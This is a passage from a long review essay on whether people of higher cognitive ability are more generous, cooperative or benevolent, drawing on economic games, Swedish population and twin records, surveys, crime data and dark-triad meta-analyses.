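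The finding could be correct even if this theory is wrong. However their brains evolved, people who do well on reasoning tests are probably also better at following written instructions and noticing that defection always pays more.

A much larger Danish study, *Second Thoughts on Free Riding* (Nielsen, Tyran and Wengström, 2013), had a negative result. It analysed an online public goods game with 2,081 adults aged 18 to 80. Each member of a four-person group had 50 kroner, and the experimenters doubled the pot. Participants also stated how much they would contribute for each of 11 possible average contributions by the others. This method separates selfish players from pessimists, who contribute nothing only because they expect others to do the same.

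In the standard version of the game, 68% of participants gave more when others gave more, and 15% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Each additional correct answer on the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions with tempting but wrong answers, was associated with a chance of free riding about 5 percentage points higher. Scores on a matrix test did not predict free riding in three of the four analyses.

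Some of this difference may come from how well participants understood the game. About half of all participants correctly answered all six questions about its incentives, compared with 86% of free riders. The link with reflection was also less robust when Nielsen and colleagues excluded participants who had made mistakes.

A similar game in Heidelberg produced the opposite result. In *Smart or Selfish* (Lohse, 2014), 108 students played once in groups of four, again with a doubled pot. Students who solved none of the reflection puzzles contributed 44% of their money, while those who solved all three contributed 73%. The rank correlation was 0.34. The share of students who contributed everything rose from 15% among the lowest scorers to 50% among the highest scorers, while the share who contributed nothing hardly changed.

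Lohse tested whether confusion could explain this by having another 64 students share the pot with a computer program. The program received no money and its contribution was fixed in advance, so contributing helped nobody. These students still put in 26% on average. The lowest scorers put in 36% and the others about 25%, but the difference was not significant. Confusion therefore seems, if anything, to have made low scorers look more generous, and it cannot explain why high scorers contributed more to a pot shared with people. The lowest scorers' contributions did not differ significantly between pots shared with people and pots shared with the computer.

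The Danish and German results do not directly contradict each other, because Nielsen and colleagues counted people who never contribute, while Lohse measured average contributions. Reflective people could be more likely both to give everything and to give nothing. But reflective students in Heidelberg were no more likely to free-ride, so the samples or procedures must also have mattered.

In an experiment in Munich, 154 business students earned money by colouring in circles, and some had to colour far more circles than others. They then played a public goods game in groups of three. Overall, students who solved all three reflection puzzles contributed about 51%, the same as the rest. But among students who had done little work, lower scorers contributed 63% and higher scorers 48%. Among those who had worked hard, lower scorers contributed 44% and higher scorers 55%, a difference that was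 not significant. Lower scorers seem to have shared money more readily when it took little work to earn, while higher scorers seem to have treated all the money alike. The correlation a researcher finds could therefore depend on how participants obtained their money.

In another public goods game, published by Kobe Millet and Siegfried Dewitte in 2007, people who contributed more than their share were more intelligent than those who contributed exactly their share or less. Millet and Dewitte suggested that generosity advertises intelligence. But Kanazawa and Fontaine point out that the game was unusual because participants first watched a group fall just short twice, with 95% and then 98% of the required contributions. After seeing this, participants might have contributed extra to secure their own share of the reward. People who contributed exactly their share were also slightly less intelligent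 than those who contributed less, though not significantly so, which does not fit a steady rise in generosity with intelligence.

### Giving in the dictator game

A dictator does not need to predict anyone's behaviour, so if clever players give less, it cannot be simply because they expect less from others. Even so, the results conflict. In *Share and Share Alike?* (2004), Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman had people at two American universities divide $10 with someone else, and found that scores on a cognitive test helped to explain how much they gave, especially among women. In *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* (2015), Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara describe this relationship as negative, meaning that higher scorers gave less. They also report a negative relationship in a 2002 experiment by Hermann Brandstätter and Werner Güth, which is sometimes cited as a null result.

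Chen and colleagues found in 2013 that students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more in a dictator game and in a series of small decisions about dividing money. But students with higher university grades gave less. If ability itself made people generous, higher grades would be unlikely to go with less giving. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found no link between school test scores and dictator giving. Highly intelligent Chinese children in a 2012 study were also no more generous than their classmates in the dictator game or the public goods game.

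Part of the problem is that the standard game sets only one price for generosity. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara used 24 decisions with different prices. They analysed 96 dictators at a university in Rome and classed each as reflective for solving at least two of the three puzzles, or impulsive for giving the tempting wrong answer at least twice.

When giving reduced their own payoff, reflective dictators gave 7.9% of the amount available to the recipient and impulsive dictators gave 11.5%. When giving cost them nothing, reflective dictators gave 74% and impulsive dictators gave 64%. When one choice was best for both people, both groups took about 95% of the available gain. The differences were modest, but they suggest that which group is more generous depends on whether giving reduces the giver's own payoff.

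### When helping costs little or nothing

In *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (2015), Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González studied the same issue with 150 students in California and 158 in Madrid. The Californian students chose four times between an equal split of $2 each and an unequal one. The researchers measured reflection with a seven-question version of the test.

| Unequal option | Share who chose it | Relationship with reflection |
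|---|---|---|
| $2 for oneself, $1 for the other | 14% | Reflective people chose it less |
| $3 for oneself, $1 for the other | 77% | No clear relationship |
| $2 for oneself, $4 for the other | 58% | Reflective people chose it more |
| $3 for oneself, $5 for the other | 69% | Reflective people chose it more |

The largest difference appeared when a student could give someone else an extra $2 for free but would end up with less than that person. Nearly 80% of students with above-median reflection scores gave the money, compared with about 42% of the others. In the last choice, a student could give up a dollar to stop the other person from getting ahead. About 42% of the less reflective students did so, compared with fewer than 20% of the more reflective students.

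Corgnet and colleagues interpreted the choices with a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a person receives *x* and the other receives *y*, her satisfaction is

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The number *α* measures envy, or how much a person dislikes being behind others, and *β* measures compassion, or how much she dislikes being ahead. Someone who cares only about her own money has zero for both. An egalitarian has positive values for both because she dislikes both kinds of inequality. A spiteful person has positive envy and negative compassion, so she enjoys being ahead. An altruist has negative envy and positive compassion because she prefers others to have more, whether they are ahead or behind.

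Reflective students were mostly mild altruists. For example, a person with an *α* of −0.1 and a *β* of 0.2 values $2 for herself and $4 for the other at 2.2, more than the 2.0 she gets from $2 each, so she gives when it costs her nothing. But she values $3 for herself and $1 for the other at 2.6, so she will not give up a dollar to help someone who is behind. Less reflective students varied more and were more often egalitarian or spiteful.

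The Madrid experiment supported the pattern for free help, though less strongly. Corgnet and colleagues added two choices in which a student could give up €2 to give the other person €6 more. When the recipient would otherwise have had only €4, 40% of the more reflective students and 45% of the less reflective students did so. When the recipient already had as much as the giver, 15% of the more reflective students and 16% of the less reflective students did. Neither difference was significant. In Madrid, the more reflective students were less likely to be strong altruists, who would accept a larger loss to help, but this was not true in California.

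The reflection score explained these choices better than Raven's test did. In California the two scores correlated at 0.43, and once Corgnet and colleagues included both in their analysis, Raven's no longer predicted any of the choices. The habit of checking a first impression may matter more here than the capacity to solve hard problems. But the design could have exaggerated the importance of this habit, because one option was always an equal split. That option looks fair at a glance, but a student who checked the numbers might notice that choosing it denied someone money for no reason.

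### Altruism and ability in the same people

Economists at Universitat Jaume I in Spain measured both altruism and cognitive ability in 162 students, since the two may affect cooperation differently. In a first session, the students took a test of abstract reasoning and played a dictator game with €10. Those with higher reasoning scores gave slightly less (rank correlation −0.17).

Without telling the students, the economists then put them into four groups by whether they were high or low in altruism and in reasoning. Within these groups, each student played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, then three repeated games of ten rounds each. Before every choice, students predicted how many players would cooperate.

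In the one-shot games, more altruistic students cooperated more and students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less. Each extra euro a student gave in the dictator game was associated with about 22% higher odds of cooperating, and a reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 45% lower odds. Students high in both altruism and reasoning cooperated about as much as students low in both.

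High-reasoning students also expected less cooperation in the one-shot games, and at first their predictions were more accurate. But reasoning still had a negative effect on cooperation after the economists accounted for these expectations. These students may have been quicker to see that defection paid more. If so, two people who give the same amount as dictators may behave differently in a one-shot dilemma because one understands its incentives better, and the one who defects isn't necessarily less caring.

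In the first repeated game, the effect of reasoning changed direction. A score one standard deviation higher was now associated with about 50% higher odds of cooperating. The economists conclude that ability counteracts altruism in one-shot games and reinforces it in the first repeated game. The evidence for reinforcement is thin, because altruism had no detectable effect in the repeated games. The data do show that students with higher scores adjusted more to the situation, cooperating when a partner could reward them and defecting when nobody could. By the second repeated game, neither reasoning nor altruism predicted cooperation, whereas in the longer games that Proto and colleagues ran in 2019, the gap in cooperation between higher- and lower-ability players grew with experience.

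### Whether intuition favours cooperation

Other researchers have tried to change how much people deliberate instead of comparing people with different abilities. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly contributed more in public goods games. They proposed that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness is calculated. On this view, people learn from daily life that cooperation benefits them and apply this lesson automatically, and they realize that a one-shot game is an exception only if they reflect.

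*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) describes the main techniques and their weaknesses. Some experimenters set a time limit, usually five to ten seconds. But participants can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions, and many miss the deadline. Excluding those who miss it distorts the result. In the Danish experiment, which had no time limit, the typical free rider took 459 seconds and the typical conditional cooperator took 87. If most of the people who miss a deadline are free riders, excluding them will make the remaining group look more cooperative even if the deadline changed nobody's decision.

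Another technique is mental load, in which participants hold a string of digits in memory while they choose. This can reduce deliberation but not increase it. In priming experiments, experimenters tell participants to rely on intuition or reason, or ask them to write about a time when one of the two served them well. Participants may then choose whatever they think an intuitive person is supposed to choose.

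The evidence that intuition makes people cooperative is weak. Across 82 one-shot cooperation experiments with 29,315 participants, promoting intuition raised cooperation by only 2.2 percentage points. Most of that came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason, which participants may have taken as a hint to be generous. Without those six, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). In preregistered experiments, it was 0.8 points. A single experiment would need more than 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point effect.

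The results for giving are similar. Across 60 experiments with 12,574 participants, promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041). Most of the experiments used dictator games, and the rest used donations to charity. Only 13 showed a clear effect, with promoting intuition reducing giving in eight and increasing it in five. Neither the size of the stakes nor the sex of the participants explained why the results differed.

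An average near zero could hide opposite effects on different people. When Lohse gave 112 students seven seconds to decide on their contributions, the link between reflection scores and contributions disappeared. Students who had solved two or three puzzles contributed less than similar students without a deadline, while time pressure made no significant difference to the others. This suggests that the reflective students needed time to make generous choices, the opposite of what Rand and colleagues proposed. However, this is one experiment, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds across the literature.

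Capraro added a meta-analysis to his review in a 2023 revision and concludes that intuition supports self-preservation more than kindness or selfishness in general. People acting on intuition avoid harm to themselves, dislike having less than others, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so is risky. Their dislike of having less resembles the envy that Corgnet and colleagues found among less reflective students.

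### Why thinking longer differs from being more able

Even a perfect experiment on deliberation would leave the question about ability open, because a time limit changes only how long a person thinks about one choice. People of high and low ability may differ in vocabulary, education, income and what they have learned from years of dealing with others, and a time limit changes none of these.

Response times can mislead for the same reason. Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues (2017) found in *Thinking fast, thinking badly* that wrong answers to the reflection puzzles came faster than right ones, so a quick response to those puzzles often means the person missed the trap. In a game about money, a slow response may instead come from a dilemma. Nielsen and colleagues think their free riders took so long because they were struggling with the decision to break a social norm. The free riders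 had higher reflection scores, but the difference in speed remained after the researchers accounted for those scores.

The near-zero effect of promoting intuition weakens one explanation for the negative results, that everyone's first impulse is to share and clever people are better at suppressing it. It does not show that ability is unrelated to generosity.

### Confusion, small stakes and student samples

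Confusion can make equally caring groups look different. Suppose people who understand a public goods game contribute 30% on average, and those who don't contribute 50% because they pick a number near the middle. If half of the low scorers and a tenth of the high scorers are confused, the low scorers will contribute 40% and the high scorers 32%. This could explain some negative findings, including part of the Danish one. It cannot explain Lohse's positive result, which became slightly stronger among students who could name the contribution that would earn them the most.

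Dictator games are simpler, as were Corgnet and colleagues' choices between two pairs of numbers, but the stakes in those choices were tiny. In each California session of 12 or 14 people, the researchers paid out only one participant's choice in one of the four decisions. A student who gave up a dollar could therefore expect to lose about two cents. Contributing everything cost a student €2 in Heidelberg and about $4 in Denmark. People who give up such amounts might not give up a week's wages, and a relationship between ability and giving that is absent at low stakes could appear at higher ones.

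The samples are also narrow. Kanazawa and Fontaine estimated that only three of their 68 participants had an IQ below 100, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The Danish experiment had the broadest sample, although its volunteers were younger, richer and better educated than the average Dane. Since there was more free riding among reflective people in that sample, the positive results from students are weak evidence that clever people in general are more generous.

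The most consistent finding is that reflective people in California, Madrid and Rome were more willing to let someone else gain when it cost them nothing. In the two samples that Corgnet and colleagues studied, they were also less often spiteful or strictly egalitarian. When helping did cost them money, they gave less than others in Rome and about as much in California and Madrid. Free help benefits the person who receives it, but giving it requires very little concern for that person.

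## Population records and surveys of giving, voting and altruism

Most laboratory games involve students and a few dollars. Researchers can use government records and large surveys to learn how people of different ability treat others in ordinary life. The largest study of this kind, published by Elinder and Erixson in the *Economic Journal* in 2025, covers nearly a whole generation of Swedish men.

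### Swedish records on 1.2 million people

The men were born between 1951 and 1979 and took the army's ability test when they enlisted. Elinder and Erixson used Sweden's personal identity numbers to link each man's score to tax, voting and vehicle records from when the men were on average around 50. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for every additional standard deviation of ability. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports these published figures. The comparison of highest and lowest scorers comes from the earlier working paper.

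| Behaviour | What the researchers counted | Increase per standard deviation | Highest scorers compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | At least one gift of 200 kronor or more in 2012–2015 | 40% | More than 5 times as likely |
| Voting | Voting in the 2009 European Parliament election | 31% | More than 3 times as likely |
| Eco-friendly car | Someone in the household owned one in 2007–2015 | 14% | Almost twice as likely |

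These percentages are relative to different starting rates. In the working paper, about 17% of men gave to charity, and an extra standard deviation of ability raised that share by 7.1 percentage points. It raised voting by 12.8 points from about 43%, and the figure for cars by 1.7 points from about 12%. These increases correspond to correlations of roughly 0.19 for giving, 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for cars, so ability modestly predicts whether a particular man gives or votes and barely predicts his choice of car.

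All three behaviours became more common with every step up the nine-point scale. They were more closely related to scores on the logical and verbal parts of the test than to scores on the spatial and technical parts. The logical part is the best measure of general intelligence. Among about 3,000 women who had volunteered for service, higher scorers also gave and voted more, but the relationship between scores and cars was not statistically significant.

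### Comparing twin brothers

Upbringing could explain part of these relationships, so Elinder and Erixson also compared twin brothers. The working paper used 5,890 pairs, but *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the published study used 5,786.

The method assumes that a man's behaviour depends on his ability, his personality, and a family term that is the same for both brothers. Subtracting one brother from the other removes the family term:

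difference in behaviour = *β* × (difference in ability) + *γ* × (difference in personality) + chance.

Growing up in a home that encouraged giving raises the chance that each brother gives, so its effect cancels out when the two are compared. The number *β* depends only on whether the higher-scoring brother gives more often than his twin. In 70% of the pairs in the working paper, the brothers' scores differed by at least one point on the nine-point scale, so there was plenty of variation within pairs.

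The relationships were weaker within twin pairs but did not disappear. In the working paper, the effect of one standard deviation of ability on giving fell from 7.6 percentage points among twins in general to 4.7 within pairs, and the effect on voting fell from 12.9 to 4.8. The within-pair effects are increases of 26% for giving and 11% for voting. The effect on cars was 13% and barely significant, but Petrova reports that it was not significant in the published version. She also reports that shared background accounts for about half of the overall association.

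The comparison rules out anything that affected both twins equally, such as their parents' income or the neighbourhood they grew up in. It does not rule out influences that differed between them, such as a serious illness or a different group of friends. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by their parents and quarter of birth, so they could not separate identical twins from fraternal twins, who differ in many of their genes. A gene that affects both reasoning and patience could make one brother score higher and also vote more often.

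Comparing brothers can even increase the bias from some of these influences. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, a study that used the same kind of test scores, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) explain that only brothers with different scores affect the estimate. Brothers usually have similar abilities, so something unusual may have happened to those who differ. For example, if a childhood head injury lowered one twin's score and also made him less organised, it would distort a comparison with his brother more than one with a stranger.

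Errors in the test have the opposite effect, making the relationship within pairs look weaker than it is. If a test has a reliability of 0.85 and brothers' scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.70, because subtraction removes much of the real variation and none of the error. Elinder and Erixson corrected for such errors and found nearly the same results.

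*Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, a report by Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, which funded the project, concludes that the associations probably reflect a causal effect of ability. This is reasonable for giving and voting, since family background, the most obvious alternative explanation, accounts for only part of the relationship. But the twin data cannot show why ability would have this effect.

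### What a gift, a vote and a car cost

Elinder and Erixson chose these behaviours because they mainly benefit others, but do not claim that any is mainly prosocial. People could do each of them for reasons that have little to do with concern for others.

Giving to charity is the best evidence of benevolence among the three, because the donor loses money and strangers usually benefit. But the threshold for counting as a donor was low, at one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) in four years. For a man earning 300,000 kronor a year, that is less than 0.02% of his income over the period. Someone who gave 200 kronor every month counted the same as someone who gave it once. The relationship was also positive when Elinder and Erixson measured the amounts donated, so it does not depend on this threshold alone.

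The records missed some generosity. They included a gift only if the donor gave the charity his identity number, and the charity had to be officially approved and either help people in need or promote research. They left out cash put in a collection box, money given to an unemployed sister, and an afternoon spent fixing a neighbour's roof. If men with lower scores were more likely to help in these ways, the study exaggerates the difference in generosity.

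Voting takes perhaps half an hour, which is hard to justify on purely selfish grounds because one vote almost never decides an election. Bangum, Geys and Sorensen (2025), in *Pro-social preferences and the paradox of voting*, note that theorists often explain turnout by concern for others. A voter who cares about millions of people may think a tiny chance of helping them all is worth the trouble. But people also vote out of habit or duty, because they enjoy politics, or to support a party that promises to cut their own taxes. Elinder and Erixson had no information on how anyone voted or why.

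The car is the weakest evidence. Eco-friendly cars typically cost more than similar conventional ones, so buying one can resemble a contribution to a public good. However, a car counted as eco-friendly if its main or secondary fuel was ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity, which included cars that could run on ethanol but whose owners filled them with petrol. The owner could also be the man's wife or another member of his household. Some buyers may only have wanted lower fuel bills.

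Cognitive ability also predicts behaviour with a large selfish benefit. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond reports that, in another part of the same project, men with higher scores were more likely to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and did so sooner. The researchers again compared twin brothers. Vaccination protects the person who has it as well as other people, so more able people may be better at doing what experts and authorities recommend, whether it helps themselves or others. If so, part of the relationship between ability and giving or voting could come from being well informed and organised.

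### Income, education and civic knowledge

The relationship between ability and giving remained when the researchers adjusted for annual income, a result Erixson calls surprising in Uppsala University's account. Higher earners can give away 200 kronor more easily, but annual income is an imperfect guide to how easily someone can afford a gift. Two men with the same salary may differ greatly in savings, debts and job security, and more able men may be better off in all three.

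Understanding of tax rules is unlikely to explain any link between cognitive ability and recorded giving in Sweden. Donors in the United States have to claim tax deductions themselves, so those who understand the rules may be more likely to appear in the records, but in Sweden the charity reported the gift. A man who gave at least 2,000 kronor in a year got a quarter of it back as a tax reduction, up to a limit. Elinder and Erixson found no clustering of gifts at 2,000 kronor, so few people seem to have chosen the amount in order to qualify.

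Education is more important. In the working paper, adjusting for income, education, marriage and children together made little difference to the twin estimates. Petrova reports that the published version also adjusted for the municipality where each man lived, and that education explained part of the relationship. Most of the relationship remained, according to the Elinder and Erixson abstract. Schools may teach people to care about distant strangers, but they may also teach them which charities exist and what the European Parliament does.

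This kind of knowledge could explain more than the adjustments suggest. The researchers counted years of schooling, but people with the same number of years can learn very different amounts about public affairs. Turnout in the election was only 45.5%, and many people who stayed at home may have known little about what was at stake. A person who knows more can see more reasons to vote without caring more about other people.

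*Learning to give*, a study of siblings in Wisconsin, used polygenic scores, which here add up many small genetic differences to predict years of schooling. People whose genes predicted more schooling were more likely to donate blood and give to charity, and shared family environment also contributed. Donating blood requires no money, which is further evidence that income is not the whole explanation. But genes predict schooling partly through traits such as persistence, so the result is not specific to cognitive ability.

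Elinder and Erixson also had an army personality rating based on emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. It did not predict any of the three behaviours once they accounted for ability and compared twins. They had no measure of empathy, so they could not test whether more able men gave more because they felt more empathy for the recipients.

### Generosity as a costly signal

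People may also give to look good. According to the theory of costly signalling, an act that looks wasteful can reveal a hidden quality if it is harder on people who lack that quality. Suppose a man gives 1,000 kronor at a public dinner and receives admiration worth 1,500 kronor to him. If he is capable and can easily earn the money back, he comes out ahead. For a man with poor prospects, losing 1,000 kronor might hurt as much as losing 2,000 would hurt the first man, so the same admiration would not make up for the loss. Observers can then infer that donors tend to be capable, even if none of them cares about the charity.

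Signalling requires an audience, so it should produce a stronger relationship in public than in private. *Social class and prosociality* (2025) tests this indirectly. It combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies and found that people of higher social class were slightly more prosocial (*r* = 0.065). The correlation was also 0.065 when others could see what people did, but only 0.016 when they could not. In private, a person of above-median class has a 50.5% chance of being above the median in prosocial behaviour.

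The correlation was also larger when people gave up money, time or other resources (0.079) than when they only said they intended to help (0.039). The paper concludes that helping is harder for people with fewer resources. If that is right, richer and poorer people may want to help almost equally but differ in how easily they can.

Class is different from cognitive ability, although the two tend to go together, and studies of public and private behaviour may differ in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring care from public generosity, because a difference between groups that nearly disappears in private may have more to do with reputation than with concern for others.

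Signalling does not explain the Swedish results very well. A car is much easier for other people to see than a monthly bank transfer to a charity, which is nearly invisible to friends and colleagues. If men with high scores mainly wanted to impress others, ability should probably have predicted their choice of car better than their giving, but the relationship with cars was much weaker. This comparison is only suggestive, because donors can talk about their gifts and neighbours may not recognise a car that runs on biodiesel.

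### How people describe their own altruism

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about their motives directly. Elinder and Erixson had survey answers from 581 of the enlisted men, who rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average. If this is treated as a correlation, a man above the median in ability has about a 55% chance of being above the median in self-rated altruism. Under their agreement with the respondents, Elinder and Erixson could not link these answers to the tax records, so they could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave.

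The question came from *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measured altruism with two questions. One asked how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The other asked how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in local currency. The researchers chose these questions because the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. They had no ability test, so they asked people to rate their own maths ability from 0 to 10.

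Falk and colleagues found that altruism rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each additional point in self-rated maths skill. Elinder and Erixson contrast this with their figure of 0.15, but the two figures use different units. If maths ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, Falk and colleagues' figure would be 0.11 per standard deviation, the same as Elinder and Erixson found when they replaced the army test with the same maths question.

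People who rated their maths skill higher were also more willing to take revenge and punish unfair behaviour, by 0.040 standard deviations per point. This association was nearly as large as the one for altruism and appeared in almost every country. The measure includes both willingness to punish people who treat others unfairly, which can be public-spirited, and people's willingness to take revenge for themselves even when it leaves them worse off. Falk and colleagues also found that people with higher maths ratings were more patient, more willing to take risks, more trusting and more likely to return favours.

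One explanation is that able people have stronger social preferences of every kind. Another is that some people tend to choose high numbers on a scale, so they rate their maths, kindness and vengefulness all highly. The second cannot account for the Swedish survey result, because the army measured ability with a test. Men with higher scores could still have been more aware of which answer sounds good.

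Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, examined what connects intelligence to helping others. They gave 518 Chinese undergraduates Raven's matrices and questionnaires on helping, empathy, and moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Students with higher Raven's scores reported helping more. They also reported more concern for others, more skill at seeing other points of view, and a stronger moral identity, and these differences statistically accounted for the relationship between intelligence and helping.

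This is one of the few results suggesting that more intelligent people care more. But the students reported their own helping and empathy (Tyshko, 2020, *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*). A student who likes to think of herself as kind will rate herself highly on every questionnaire, so her answers will agree with one another even if she rarely helps anyone. The researchers also measured everything at about the same age, so they could not tell whether empathy led to helping or whether people who help come to see themselves as empathetic.

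By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports on two studies in which people with higher ability endorsed all the moral values measured less strongly. They may care less about morality, or they may be more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements. Either way, the result makes it harder to believe that able people simply give the most virtuous answer to every question.

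### Changes in old age

Comparing the same people over time removes more background influences than comparing twins, because a person's genes and childhood stay the same. Russell James did this in 2011 with the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. According to Elinder and Erixson, he found that cognitive decline predicted lower charitable giving.

However, people lose more than reasoning ability as they age. Someone with a failing memory may also be ill, leave the house less and meet fewer people who ask for donations. Her children may have taken over her bank account. Any of these changes could reduce her giving even if she cares about others as much as ever.

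Helping others may also affect cognitive ability. The University of Texas at Austin's *Helping Others Shown To Slow Cognitive Decline* describes an analysis of the same survey in which cognitive decline slowed when people began helping others and kept doing so. The analysis covered 31,303 people between 1998 and 2020, according to HealthDay's *Helping Others Linked to Higher Level of Cognitive Function* (2025). Volunteering can keep people active, and people in cognitive decline may have to stop volunteering. Either effect would make ability and helping decline together.

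James's other 2011 study, *Cognitive skills in the charitable giving decisions of the elderly*, gave 18 narrow cognitive tests to 331 healthy people with an average age of 76. Only tests of spatial memory and drawing predicted whether they gave to charity. With 18 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 60% chance of at least one significant result even if none of the abilities is related to giving. The finding also fits poorly with the Swedish records, in which logical and verbal ability were the best predictors.

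### Childhood disadvantage and trust

If intelligence led people to treat others well in all circumstances, its effects should not depend much on where they grew up. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) tested a related idea in a nationally representative sample of 24,140 people in the United Kingdom, measuring their memory, verbal fluency and reasoning and asking how much they trusted other people in general.

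People with higher cognitive ability were more trusting, but this relationship was much weaker among those who were disadvantaged as children. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's current socioeconomic position. People disadvantaged as children also had lower ability scores and less trust on average.

A possible explanation is that able people are better at learning what to expect from others. A clever child with reliable adults may learn that trusting people usually works out well, while an equally clever child whom adults often let down may learn to be careful. The study did not test this directly, but it would fit the repeated games, in which higher scorers became more cooperative as they gained experience with cooperative partners.

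Trust is a belief about how others will behave, so it differs from benevolence. A nurse who cares about her patients may still suspect that most people would cheat her, and a confidence trickster may rightly believe that most people are honest. But people who expect to be cheated may be less willing to give or cooperate. Studies that include few people from deprived backgrounds could therefore overestimate how strongly ability predicts prosocial behaviour in the whole population.

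### Cognitive ability and violent crime

Frisell and colleagues linked the Swedish enlistment scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to their criminal convictions up to 2009. They counted assault, robbery, threats, homicide and similar offences, but excluded sexual crimes. Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 on the nine-point scale, and men with at least one averaged 3.8.

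A probit model, which converts a score into a probability using a bell curve, gave a coefficient of −0.19 per point of ability. If 5.5% of men with an average score have a conviction, this implies that about 2.4% of men scoring two points (one standard deviation) higher have one. Adjusting for childhood income, living with a single mother and the size of the local town hardly changed the result.

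Comparing brothers changed the coefficient more. It was −0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.10 for full brothers. With the full-brother coefficient, the rate among men two points above average would be about 3.6% instead of 2.4%. Errors in the test alone would move that coefficient closer to zero, but only to between −0.17 and −0.14, so something in the brothers' shared background probably explains the rest of the change.

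The remaining relationship could come from traits that brothers do not fully share, such as impulsiveness. Frisell and colleagues also think that offenders with lower ability may be easier to identify, more truthful under questioning and less successful in court. Able men may therefore have fewer convictions for violence partly because they are better at avoiding conviction.

Even if men with higher cognitive ability are less violent, they may not care more about others. Suppose two men walk away from an insult outside a bar, so neither gets a conviction. One does not want to hurt anybody. The other would enjoy hitting the stranger, but he remembers his good job and the camera above the door. Foresight, self-control and having more to lose can all prevent violence without any concern for the victim, just as they can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. A conviction is also a poor guide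 to lasting callousness, since a man can be convicted after one drunken fight without having antisocial personality disorder, a persistent pattern of disregard for others.

More than 93% of the full brothers had no violent conviction. This measure does not distinguish between them, though some must have spent their weekends looking after a sick friend and others must never have helped anyone.

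## Personality tests, dark traits and skill at reading others

Psychologists use personality tests to measure how callous or manipulative people are, including people with no criminal record. They can then check whether these traits become more or less common as cognitive ability rises.

### The dark triad and two opposed predictions

In 2002, Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". People taking a Machiavellianism questionnaire rate how far they agree with cynical views, such as that the best way to handle others is to tell them what they want to hear. In a common narcissism questionnaire, people choose one statement from each pair, such as that they are more capable than other people or that they have a lot to learn from them. Psychopathy questionnaires ask about callousness, recklessness and lack of remorse. In prisons,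 trained raters usually complete the Psychopathy Checklist instead, using an interview and the prisoner's file. The checklist covers superficial charm, habitual lying, living off others and early behaviour problems, and scores run from 0 to 40.

None of these tests measures how well a person manipulates others. Someone who agrees that flattery works may be a clumsy flatterer.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two predictions. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that more intelligent people exploit others more. Paulhus and Williams had suggested that intelligence might reduce the consequences people face for damaging their relationships. The hypothesis also fits the evolutionary arms race, in which the best manipulators prosper. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate more because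 they find it harder to succeed in ways society values.

The results supported neither hypothesis. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between ability and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies and reached similar estimates:

| Trait | Number of correlations | People | Correlation with ability | 95% interval |
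|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 15 | 1,901 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Narcissism | 13 | 2,634 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Psychopathy | 152 | 34,253 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |

A person above the median in ability has about a 48% chance of being above the median in psychopathy. For Machiavellianism, the chance would be only 52% even if the true correlation were at the top of its interval.

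There is much less evidence on Machiavellianism and narcissism than on psychopathy. Michels had too few studies to reliably estimate how much the true correlation varies between groups, so the intervals for these two traits describe the studies analyzed and may not hold elsewhere. O'Boyle and colleagues did find some variation, with a correlation between Machiavellianism and ability of 0.08 among students and −0.04 among other people.

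Individual samples can also differ sharply from the average. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, tested 701 people and found that IQ correlated −0.20 with narcissism and −0.02 with Machiavellianism. They measured sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain, instead of psychopathy, and sadism correlated −0.24 with IQ. They could not explain why their narcissism results differed from those of the meta-analyses.

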